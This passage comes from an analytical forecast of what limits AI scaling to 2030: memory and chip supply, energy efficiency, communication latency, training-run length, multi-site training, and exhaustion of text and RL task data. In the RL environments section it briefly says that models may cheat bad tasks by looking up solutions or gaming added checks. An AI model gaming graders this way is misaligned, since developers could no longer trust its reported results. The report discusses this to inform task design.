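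Other figures in the same report are hard to reconcile with the 60%. Manufacturers would reportedly have to increase output by about 12% a year for two years to close the gap, while the research firm Counterpoint expects growth of about 7.5% a year. At those rates, supply would be only about 8% short after two years. These growth figures may refer to all kinds of memory rather than to HBM.

A 40% shortfall means that supply meets only 60% of what buyers want. AI computing capacity can still grow during the shortfall, because supply is growing along with demand. If demand for HBM grows 1.9× a year, as the market did in 2025, supply is about nine months behind. If demand grows only 1.5× a year, the lag is fifteen months. The lag stays that long only if supply then grows as fast as demand, and Chey's forecast suggests that supply may not keep pace for some time.

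Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Albergotti (2026) in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that shortages of HBM and other components were limiting how quickly AI could scale, though he thought slower progress might be a good thing. He said of the bottleneck, "Right now, it's memory chips, but it'll probably be something else tomorrow". He did not estimate how long the shortages had delayed progress. His description fits the record since 2024, as memory became scarce soon after the packaging shortage eased. A forecast that assumes unlimited growth once one shortage ends is therefore likely to be too fast.

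### Ways to get more from limited supply

AI chip designers could get more logic wafers by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. Most of the supply is still available to bid for, since AI chips used only about 12% of it in 2025. There is precedent for one buyer dominating a process, as Apple took around 90% of TSMC's 3 nm production in 2023. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that devoting all of TSMC's capacity at 5 nm and below to AI chips would allow training runs about ten times larger. That increase would equal two and a half years of growth at the current rate, but only if memory and packaging kept up.

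Memory makers have already shifted much of their capacity to HBM. Much of the growth in HBM production from 2023 to 2024 came from lines that had made ordinary memory, and Micron has since closed Crucial, its consumer brand. The shift has hurt other industries. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that in June 2026 American trade associations for carmakers, telecoms companies, medical-device makers and retailers appealed to the Trump administration over memory shortages. Further shifts could therefore meet political resistance as well as rising prices. Almost all advanced packaging capacity already serves AI, so little remains to shift.

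AI companies can afford much higher memory prices. The four designers' components cost $52 billion in 2025, while Nvidia's B300s alone sold for about $23 billion in one quarter, so most chips would stay profitable even if memory costs rose a lot. Higher prices mostly affect who gets the existing supply, but they can also fund new plants. Large customers have reportedly offered to fund production lines for SK Hynix and to pay for its EUV machines. This should increase the memory supply within a few years but add little in 2027, because the plants take so long to build.

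Lower-precision arithmetic works sooner. Halving the bits per number roughly doubles a chip's speed and halves the memory the numbers occupy. The industry has already gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. A developer that still trains with 8-bit numbers might double its speed once more by switching to 4, if the model's quality held up. That doubling equals about nine months of growth at present rates, and there is no obvious way to repeat it.

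New designs can also use scarce components more efficiently. A B300 has twice the memory of an H200 but performs 2.5 times as many operations, so it needs about a fifth less memory for the same computing capacity. Designers could reduce this ratio of memory to computing capacity further, but they would risk leaving the chip short of data, especially when it runs large models for customers. A new design takes at least a year to reach production, according to IAPS, so one begun in response to the 2026 shortage would arrive in 2028 at the earliest.

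None of these measures removes the memory limit before 2027, but together they make a halt in growth unlikely. Most likely, the number of chips will rise more slowly, with better designs making up part of the difference.

### Energy efficiency and its physical limits

Operations per joule in the processors used to train AI grew about 1.28× a year from 2010 to 2024, according to Epoch AI, not counting the gain from switching to 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's newer overview gives two inconsistent rates, 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years. At 40% a year, efficiency would double in about two years. Its comparison of two Nvidia chips is closer to the slower rate, with the B200 of 2024 doing about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an improvement of roughly 32% a year.

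The computing capacity added each year is growing 2.5× annually, but energy efficiency is improving only 1.3×, so the chips sold each year need about 1.9 times as much power as the previous year's.

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for computing. Under Landauer's principle, proposed in 1961, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 draws 700 W and performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so it uses about 3.5 × 10^-13 joules per operation. If each operation erases 1,000 bits (a rough assumption), the thermodynamic minimum is about 3 × 10^-18 joules, or roughly 1/100,000 of what the H100 uses. If energy efficiency improves 1.28× a year, chips would take more than 45 years to reach that minimum.

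Engineering limits are much closer. A chip has to charge its wires to move data, and sending one bit across a millimetre of wire takes on the order of 10^-13 joules, more than a quarter of what the H100 uses for a whole operation. Designers save energy by using each number many times once it arrives, but smaller transistors do little to shorten the distances across a large chip. Fetching data from HBM takes even more energy. Lower voltages would save energy, but transistors that switch at very low voltages leak more current when they are off.

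The number of doublings these obstacles leave is much harder to estimate than the thermodynamic minimum. This matters less for a forecast to 2030, because continuing the past trend until then requires only about another threefold improvement in efficiency. Thermodynamics will not prevent that improvement, but progress could still be slower for other reasons, especially now that most of the gain from lower precision is gone.

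### The share available to one training run

World computing capacity limits a training run only through the share that one developer can get. That share is still small. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana had about 700,000 H100-equivalents when it was the largest known data centre. This was less than 5% of all the capacity sold by the end of 2025. But the largest site has been growing faster than the total. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest known site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months for the capacity added worldwide.

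In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that one laboratory might hold 10–40% of the world's AI chips and, as in its power estimate, use about 80% of them for a large run. If the world's AI chip capacity grows 2.5× a year from 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it will reach about 590 million by the start of 2030. A developer that held 20% of that capacity and used 80% of its share for one run would have about 94 million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's forecast of 100 million.

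A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs only about 20 million H100-equivalents, so world capacity could grow as little as 1.7× a year and still supply enough chips for such a run at the start of 2030. Chips become a limit if runs keep growing 5× a year. From Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, that trend reaches about 10^30 FLOP by early 2030. A run of that size would take around 100 million H100-equivalents and use up the same developer's supply. But with the 2030 efficiency and run length assumed for the power estimates, it would also need about 25 GW, so electricity would probably limit it first.

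The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that 80% of a developer's chips go to training. Hassabis told Albergotti that companies now have to balance serving customers with training. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed an analysis finding that demand for model output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If serving customers cut the training share to 40%, the largest possible run would be half as big. If runs grow 5× a year and the supply of chips grows 2.5×, the chips needed for the largest run double relative to supply each year, so the chip limit would arrive about a year earlier, around the start of 2029.

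## Communication delays and the length of a training run

A developer with enough power and chips still has to make the chips work together. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. If the work divided perfectly, the whole site could repeat GPT-4's training, which took 90 to 100 days, in about 31 hours. In practice, some of the work has to happen in sequence, which sets a minimum length for any run and therefore limits how large a run a developer can finish by a given date.

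### Work that has to happen in sequence

A language model consists of numbers called parameters, arranged in layers. During training, chips pass a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the layers and measure the errors in the model's predictions. They then work backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change, update the parameters and start on the next batch. The chips must have the output of one layer before they can compute the next, and must finish updating the parameters before they can process another batch.

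Within a batch, chips can share the work. They can process different tokens, hold different layers, or each do part of the arithmetic in one layer. But they have to exchange results, and this is limited by bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, and by latency, the delay before even a tiny message arrives. More links add bandwidth but don't reduce latency. The minimum length of a run is then:

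run length = (training tokens ÷ batch size) × layers × latency per layer

The term in brackets is the number of updates. Larger batches reduce it, but only up to a point.

### The useful batch size

Each batch gives a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change. Adding tokens reduces the noise, so each update achieves more, but once the estimate is fairly precise, extra tokens add little. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, quotes the standard formula for this trade-off:

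(K ÷ K_min − 1) × (D ÷ D_min − 1) = 1

K is the number of updates and D the number of tokens needed to reach a given quality. K_min and D_min are their lowest values, and D_min ÷ K_min is the critical batch size. At that size, a run needs twice the minimum number of both updates and tokens. With batches ten times larger, it needs 1.1 times the minimum updates but 11 times the minimum tokens, so the developer would save 45% of the updates and pay for 5.5 times as much compute.

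The formula is only approximate. It implies that the most token-efficient batch size is one, but Schaipp notes that with AdamW, a common method for updating parameters, the best batch size grows with the amount of training data.

The critical batch size also grows with training data. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found that it follows a power law in the number of training tokens and does not depend on model size. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* extrapolates their result to a run on 2,000 trillion tokens and gets 1.1 billion tokens per batch. Another group's formula, reproduced in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), is 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens, and gives about 360 million for the same run. Both estimates are uncertain because Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model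 with public training details, used little more than 30 trillion tokens.

The useful batch size also changes during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them, the researchers trained a billion-parameter model to slightly better quality in 43% fewer updates.

### The 2024 estimates

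In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated the largest training run that a developer could finish in three months. They assumed batches of 4 million tokens and a simplified model with 100 blocks of layers. Each block needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication. An update therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so a three-month run can make at most about 2.2 billion updates.

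That many updates can process 8.8 × 10^15 tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 result on the best use of training compute, a model should have one parameter for every 20 training tokens, or about 440 trillion here. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the limit is roughly 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Doubling the number of updates would allow twice the tokens and twice the parameters, hence four times the compute:

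largest run ∝ (batch size × run length ÷ (layers × latency))²

A run at this limit would leave most chips idle much of the time. Keeping them busy lowers the latency limit ninefold, to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Bandwidth becomes a problem in smaller runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that with H100s in eight-chip servers, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip achieves once runs exceeded about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. For the older A100, the threshold was 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because an H100 server did about three times as much arithmetic with only twice the network bandwidth.

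Doubling the number of chips makes training about 60–70% faster when bandwidth is the limit, but does not make it any faster when latency is the limit. In the bandwidth-limited case, utilisation falls in inverse proportion to roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips.

Epoch AI called the latency limit a "latency wall" in its 2024 report and used quite different assumptions.

| | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Epoch AI (2024) |
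|---|---|---|
| Run length | 3 months | 9 months |
| Batch size | 4 million tokens | 60 million tokens, rising with model size |
| Layers | 100 blocks | rising with model size |
| Latency per layer or block | 36 microseconds | 290–440 microseconds |
| Largest run | 2 × 10^31 FLOP | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 FLOP |

The two limits are close partly because differences in their assumptions offset each other. Epoch AI assumes a longer run and larger batches, which raise the limit, but also more layers and slower communication, which lower it. Because every term is squared, either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

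Both latency limits are well above the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI expected to be possible by 2030, but the bandwidth threshold is below it. If training compute grows 5× a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, runs will reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in late 2027, so under the 2024 assumptions developers would soon start to lose efficiency.

### What has changed since 2024

Batches are larger than the 4 million tokens Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million tokens. Using 63 million in the 2024 formulas raises the limits about 250-fold, which moves the bandwidth threshold from 2 × 10^28 to about 5 × 10^30 FLOP. Newer update methods may allow still larger batches. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that the Muon method, with large batches for most of the run, reached a lower error than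 AdamW did with smaller ones.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server links 72 chips at high speed instead of eight. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated an extreme version of this, in which any number of H100s could communicate as fast as chips in the same server. That raised the bandwidth threshold to 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Cutting latency tenfold as well raised it to 5 × 10^31, while cutting latency alone raised it to only 1 × 10^29. Larger servers should therefore help considerably, though less than unlimited high-speed links would.

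Sparse (mixture-of-experts) models use only some of their parameters for each token. Sparsity divides each batch among many groups of parameters, so the chips work less efficiently on smaller pieces. In the formula, a model with 16 groups has a limit 16 times lower unless its useful batch is at least four times larger. The full simulation gave a more favourable result, a threshold of 7 × 10^28 FLOP for sparse models on H100s.

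Reinforcement learning has changed the problem more. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Chips running separate attempts need to communicate little, so Epoch AI expects this training to be easier to spread over many chips than ordinary training on text. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum post, predicts that the 72-chip servers will make reinforcement learning more efficient.

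But within each attempt, the model produces tokens one after another and may have to wait for a program to finish. If every update needed new attempts lasting an hour, a 100-day run could make only 2,400 updates, however many chips it used. Developers can reduce this delay by overlapping attempts and learning from ones that started with slightly outdated parameters, though this may reduce the quality of training. The 2024 estimates did not cover this delay, which could matter more than network latency as tasks get longer. Because long tasks provide feedback slowly, they can also limit the data available for training.

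For training on text, the larger batches and servers make communication unlikely to limit runs before power does. There is too little evidence to say the same for long reinforcement-learning tasks.

### How long a run should last

A developer could avoid some of these limits by training for longer, but a long run has to start early, with older chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out the best compromise in *The longest training run*.

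Suppose that a run has to end on a fixed date and lasts d years. If hardware and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, those available at the start are worse than those at the end by a factor of exp(−gd). The output of the run, measured in effective compute, is then:

output ∝ d × exp(−gd)

The derivative is exp(−gd) × (1 − gd), which is zero at d = 1/g. A shorter run gives the chips too little time to work, while in a longer run the extra time is worth less than the better chips and methods the developer would get by waiting.

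If the combined gain is sixfold per year, g is ln 6, or 1.79, so the best length for a training run is 0.56 years, about 6.7 months. The table compares this with published estimates.

| What improves while the developer waits | Combined yearly gain | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware (2022 estimate) | 1.3× | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and methods (2022 estimate) | 2.3× | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, methods and budget (2022 estimate) | 6.4× | 6.5 months |
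| Hardware and methods (2025 estimate) | 4.1× | 8.6 months |
| Sixfold example | 6× | 6.7 months |

The 2025 estimate comes from Epoch AI, which assumed that algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year and computing performance per dollar 1.35×. Its 90% interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the growth of algorithmic efficiency is so uncertain. Epoch AI left out growing budgets because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run. In a case added in 2026, Sevilla and colleagues found that adding chips this way lengthens the best run from 6.5 to 10.2 months, using their 2022 growth rates.

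Real runs have been shorter. GPT-4's took a little over three months, Llama 3.1 405B's 72 days and Grok 3's about 120 days. This is weak evidence against the argument, because output changes slowly around the best length. With a sixfold yearly gain, a run of half the best length still achieves 82% of the maximum output, and the developer can sell the model or learn from it months earlier. Equipment failures are another reason to keep runs short. When Meta trained its OPT model, failures kept it from running a cluster of 128 servers for more than a day or two at a time.

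The length of frontier training runs is growing 1.4× a year. At that rate, it should have passed 6.7 months around August 2026 and will reach 8.6 months in May 2027, though Epoch AI's 90% interval for reaching 8.6 months is August 2025 to September 2029.

One objection is that developers rarely work to a fixed deadline. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many laboratories start runs at different times, so the model released with the most compute in any quarter will come from the laboratory whose run was closest to the best length. This is convincing for companies that own their chips. A company that rents them would do better to wait and then train briefly on a very large number of chips, up to the point where the sequential steps prevent it from going any faster.

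Faster progress in methods makes long runs less attractive. If the combined gain rose from 6× to 36× a year, g would double and the best length would halve to 3.3 months. The latency limit would fall to a quarter of its previous value, so rapid software progress would also reduce the size of the largest practical run.

### Training across distant sites

When a developer links several sites to get more power, each site can process part of every batch. The sites then combine their results and update their copies of the model. Distance adds little delay. In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that even an 11,000 km fibre loop would add only about 110 milliseconds per update, which would allow runs of up to 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Sending the data takes longer, because the sites have to exchange an adjustment for every parameter.

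Epoch AI later designed a hypothetical 10 GW training run across 23 American sites on a 4,800 km network. The run would use 5 × 10^28 FLOP and last 100 days. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, it would need 1.8 million updates of about 4.8 seconds each. Links carrying 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, would let the sites exchange their results in 0.22 seconds after each update. Even if the chips stopped computing during each exchange, the run would take only about five days longer. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

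This conclusion depends on the batch size. With the other formula's 360 million tokens per batch, each update would take about 1.5 seconds, and the same exchange would add 14% to the run. With DeepSeek's 63 million, it would add about 80%. More bandwidth could shorten the exchange to roughly 25 milliseconds and reduce that 80% to 9%, so a developer could pay to solve the problem even if useful batches turn out to be fairly small.

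Companies already train models across several sites, though mostly over short distances. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, expected Google to combine four campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, some about 50 miles apart, into a gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026.

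Google DeepMind has also reduced the need for fast links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a method in which groups of chips train separately for longer periods and exchange results without waiting for one another. Douillard's team trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In tests on Gemma 4 models, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. In simulations of equipment failures, the method kept 88% of training time useful, compared with 27% for conventional training.

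The quality results are encouraging, but a model with 12 billion parameters is 6,000 times smaller than the one in Epoch AI's 10 GW example, and small losses in quality could grow with scale. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses while they can get the power, because linked sites need more permits and have more points of failure. Forecasters would therefore do better to treat the need to link sites as a modest extra cost than as a limit on the size of runs.

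Volunteers and small companies could in principle use similar methods to pool chips over the ordinary internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that such runs are growing about 20× a year. It concludes that frontier-scale runs are technically feasible, but that organisers are unlikely to gather enough compute for one this decade.

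## Training data and feedback from long tasks

Linking sites gives a developer more power for a training run, but a larger run also needs more data. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Later stages increasingly use reinforcement learning on graded tasks. Public text is limited, so forecasters can estimate when it will run out. Developers can make more graded tasks, but good ones take money and expert time, and models learn less efficiently from long ones.

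### How much text a large run needs

The rules behind the latency estimates also give the amount of text. If a run takes C = 6ND operations for N parameters and D tokens, and D is 20N, then:

D = √(20C ÷ 6)

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens. The largest datasets that Epoch AI knew of in 2024 had around 15 trillion. Because the number of tokens needed grows with the square root of compute, training runs whose compute grows 5× a year need only about 2.2× as much text each year.

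*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compared this demand with the supply. They estimated the stock of high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and Wikipedia, at 4.6 to 17 trillion words and expected developers to exhaust it between 2023 and 2027. They estimated the stock of all text at 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion words, enough to last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

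The 2024 revision treated public human text as a single stock, equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. Its median estimate was that one training run would use the whole stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Such a run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need twice the stock.

If training runs keep growing 5× a year from Grok 4's size, they will also reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in the first half of 2028. But human text would run out at that point only if pretraining used all the compute. Reinforcement learning uses some of the compute and needs little human text, so the stock of text should last somewhat longer.

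Developers may also want to train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, the run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need 1.8 quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this practice, called overtraining, would make developers run out of text a year earlier.

### What moves the exhaustion date

If the need for text grows 2.2× a year, doubling the stock of text delays running out by only about ten months. The table shows the same calculation for other changes. It leaves out growth in the stock, which Epoch AI expected to be about 50% by 2030.

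| Change | Effect | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Filters remove 80% of the text | stock ÷ 5 | 2 years earlier |
| Four passes over the text, all equally useful | stock × 4 | 1.7 years later |
| 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | need × 2.2 | 1 year earlier |
| Images and video, 2024 estimate | stock × 1.8 | 9 months later |
| Private posts and messages | stock × 3 | 1.4 years later |
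| Images, video and audio, *AI in 2030* | stock × 10 | 2.9 years later |

The effects of filtering and repetition on the amount of training data nearly cancel out. If filters keep a fifth of 500 trillion raw tokens and the model sees each one four times, it trains on 400 trillion, though it learns less from later passes than from the first. The 2024 estimates of when data will run out already account for both filtering and repetition, so neither is a reason to change them.

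The value of images and video is much harder to judge. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the internet held about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Counting each image or second as 22 tokens adds roughly 400 trillion tokens. One existing model used 1,024 tokens per image. At that rate, the same images would count for almost 50 times as many tokens without adding any information. There is little research on how much images and video improve reasoning or programming. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that they would not prevent a shortage, whereas Epoch AI later thought they could last until 2030 if training on them proved useful enough.

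Private text from social media and messaging apps could add about 2 quadrillion tokens. But several companies control it, much of it is low quality, and training on it would seriously breach users' privacy. Paying people to write more would not help much either. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

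### Text written by models

Models can produce text far faster than people can. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Making that text good enough to train on is harder. Training repeatedly on model output can make later output more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text reduces the effect. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues called the evidence on training with model output mixed, with the best results in mathematics, programming and games, where software can check an answer.

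Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A developer can have a model write many solutions to a programming problem, then test them and keep the ones that pass as training data. This method uses compute to produce data, so the amount of data is limited by the cost of generating solutions.

Epoch AI estimated the compute needed to write training data for a new model with ten times the training compute of the older model that writes the data. The older model has N parameters and trained on D tokens, so the new one has √10 × N parameters and needs √10 × D tokens. Training the new model takes 6 × (√10 × N) × (√10 × D) = 60ND operations. Generating a token normally takes about 2N operations, but the older model has to reason step by step to write text good enough for its successor, which Epoch AI assumed would take ten times as many operations. Writing the data then takes 20N × (√10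 × D), or about 63ND operations.

Model-written data would therefore roughly double the compute needed for a training run. With compute growing 5× a year, that would take about five months to make up, a small delay compared with running out of text. The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that step-by-step reasoning makes the text good enough, and Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative.

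Reinforcement learning lets a model generate much of its own training data. According to Epoch AI, the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, and the model produced trillions of tokens attempting them. A shortage of public text is therefore unlikely to stop growth before 2030. Training this way most clearly helps with work that software can check, and it is much less certain that practice on such problems improves other skills.

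### Buying tasks and environments

A reinforcement learning environment is the software in which a model acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping site. Each task has an instruction and a grader, which may be a set of tests or another model with a marking scheme. Barber and Denain asked 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories what environments and tasks cost. The table also includes a figure from SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*.

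| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Accurate copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a quarter |
| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the normal price |

SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies. At $20,000 each, the copies would cost a few million dollars, a small sum for a frontier laboratory. Tasks cost far more in total. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Spent entirely on tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. There appears to be no public count of the tasks that any frontier laboratory owns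 or uses in a training run.

Even $1 billion is small next to OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research compute in 2026, so money alone is unlikely to be the constraint. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that the hard part was maintaining quality as they made more tasks. They could find experts but had trouble supervising them and making sure they didn't have a language model do the work.

Training on bad tasks can also reward cheating, because a model may look up the solution or find the corrected code in a repository's later history. Interviewees ranked protection against cheating above every other quality. A grader usually needs many rounds of repair before it is reliable.

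Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that laboratories should pay more per task because compute and data are complements. They assume 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens, so one run uses $480 of compute on each task. A laboratory that uses a task in five runs spends $2,400 on compute, so it makes little sense to save money by buying a $100 task. In August 2025 they predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Most prices in the interviews were lower. Their company, Mechanize, builds RL environments and would benefit from higher prices, but the point about wasted compute still holds.

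The compute cost per task is very uncertain. An estimate discussed on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is $10 to $1,000 for a hard programming task, but one reader thought this was 10 to 100 times too low.

### Why long tasks teach less

In pretraining, every token provides feedback, because the next word in the text shows whether the prediction was right. A graded attempt at a long task may provide only one result at the end, even if it took half a million tokens. If the attempt fails, it is hard to tell from that result which of hundreds of steps caused the failure.

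Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the comparison. The example below assumes 64 attempts per task, 1,000 tokens per step, a price of $15 per million tokens and a 1% chance per step of a mistake that ruins the attempt.

| | Short task | Medium task | Long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5 | 50 | 500 |
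| Tokens per attempt | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Attempts that pass | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Cost of 64 attempts | $4.80 | $48 | $480 |
| Chance that some pass and some fail | 96% | almost 100% | 34% |
| Average cost per useful set of attempts | $5 | $48 | $1,400 |

The long task has 100 times as many steps as the short one but costs 280 times as much per useful comparison. Its pass rate is also below the 2–3% minimum that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted.

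The example exaggerates the problem in one respect, since good agents notice and correct many of their own mistakes. Developers can also start with easier tasks that use the same skills and add harder ones as the model improves. They can give credit for intermediate steps, though the model can learn to cheat each added check. Where grading is the main difficulty, they can instead train the model to imitate one good solution, but someone has to produce that solution first.

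Longer attempts could use up much of the growth in compute. According to Erdil and colleagues, frontier tasks in mid-2025 already took about 100,000 tokens per attempt, and transcript length was growing about 5× a year. If reinforcement-learning compute also grows 5× a year and each token still takes the same amount of compute, the number of attempts doesn't grow.

Training attempts also take time. A reader of Redwood Research's blog asks whether training an AI to do a month's work requires attempts that last a month. For desk work it probably doesn't, because models write much faster than people. At 100 tokens per second, a 500,000-token attempt takes less than an hour and a half. But faster chips don't shorten the wait when a task depends on customers responding or a business making money.

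Human checking also gets more expensive as tasks get longer. Before using a task that the model always fails, a laboratory may have an expert complete it to confirm that it can be solved. If the expert charges $100 an hour, the usual maximum price of $2,000 buys 20 hours of work, but a single solution to a month-long task costs about $16,000. Passing tests is also weak evidence of a large project's quality. Two programs may pass the same tests even if only one is well designed, and the difference may not matter until someone has to change the code.

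These costs make it risky to extrapolate from progress on short, checkable tasks to work that takes weeks. Progress on that longer work is still possible, because skills learned on short tasks may carry over. How much they carry over is probably the most important unknown about training data for forecasts of the next few years.

### Robots and other physical-world data

Developers can copy text at almost no cost, but robots and instruments have to record new physical data:

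hours of data = machines × working hours per day × days × usable share

If 1,000 robots worked 16 hours a day for 300 days a year and all of the data were usable, they would record 4.8 million hours a year. The 10 trillion seconds of online video come to about 2.8 billion hours, so the robots would need almost 600 years to match it. With 100,000 robots, it would take about six years, so the volume of data depends on how many robots someone builds and runs. Hours of video and hours of robot work are not equally informative, however, because a robot's records include its own actions and their effects, which most video lacks.

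Simulation avoids this limit where the simulator is accurate enough, and researchers were training models in simulated physics well before they began training them in language-model environments. Ordinary use of machines will also produce some data. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2022 that widespread self-driving cars would record an unprecedented amount of road video. This data accumulates slowly at first, because the machines have to be useful enough to sell before they can collect much.

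DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, depended on databases of structures that laboratories had determined by experiment. Epoch AI expects AI for other molecules to need similar databases. Where each data point requires an experiment, as in clinical trials, more compute adds little until the results arrive.

### Better data or better methods

Forecasters usually measure hardware growth and attribute the rest of AI progress to algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that much of the rest comes from better data, especially data that resembles the tasks used to test models. His main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 although the two have almost the same architecture and training methods. Qwen3 also trained on more data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge says he has no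 detailed evidence for the claim and bases it on experience in the field.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) fitted a trend to the performance of models from different years and split progress into growth in effective parameters and growth in effective data. Effective data doubles if a new method lets a model learn as much from one token as an older method did from two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) summarises Ho and colleagues as arguing that most progress is growth in effective data, so data need not become a bottleneck.

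The amount of text needed depends heavily on how the efficiency gain is split between data and parameters. Ho and colleagues' median estimate is that compute needs halve every 8.4 months, which would give a 52-fold gain over four years. The figures here assume that the best ratio stays at 20 effective tokens per effective parameter. If the entire gain came from using data better, the run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 7 (√52) times less text, or roughly 110 trillion tokens. If it all came from using parameters better, the run would need about 7 times more text, or almost 6 quadrillion tokens.

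The two accounts are compatible to some extent. A statistical trend looks the same whether a method learns more from the same text or a filter selects better text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes both in software progress and calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer. The source of the gain matters for a forecast because a better method can also help with new text, while a developer can remove the worst pages of the web only once.

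As a test, Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a similar experiment. The researchers combined public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

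This supports Millidge, but only for small models. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about 50 million times less than Grok 4. Small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, so filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. For frontier models, heavy filtering could leave so little text that they have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger, less selective dataset. Many changes to model design also mattered because they made bigger runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured in small runs. If the two gains multiplied, they would have reduced compute 44-fold, but the yearly rate that the researchers give for both combined implies only about 15-fold, so the gains overlap or the measurements are noisy.

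The experiment also left out synthetic data and expert-written tasks, which are central to Millidge's argument about the future. He expects laboratories to keep paying experts to cover one skill after another, which would be slow and expensive, and this expectation moved him slightly towards later dates for advanced AI. If he is right, benchmark trends partly measure spending on the tested skills, and abilities that nobody pays to train will improve more slowly. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post that republished the essay, goes further and predicts disappointing progress once data runs out between 2028 and 2031. Those dates apply to text, but Millidge's argument depends more on the supply of good tasks.

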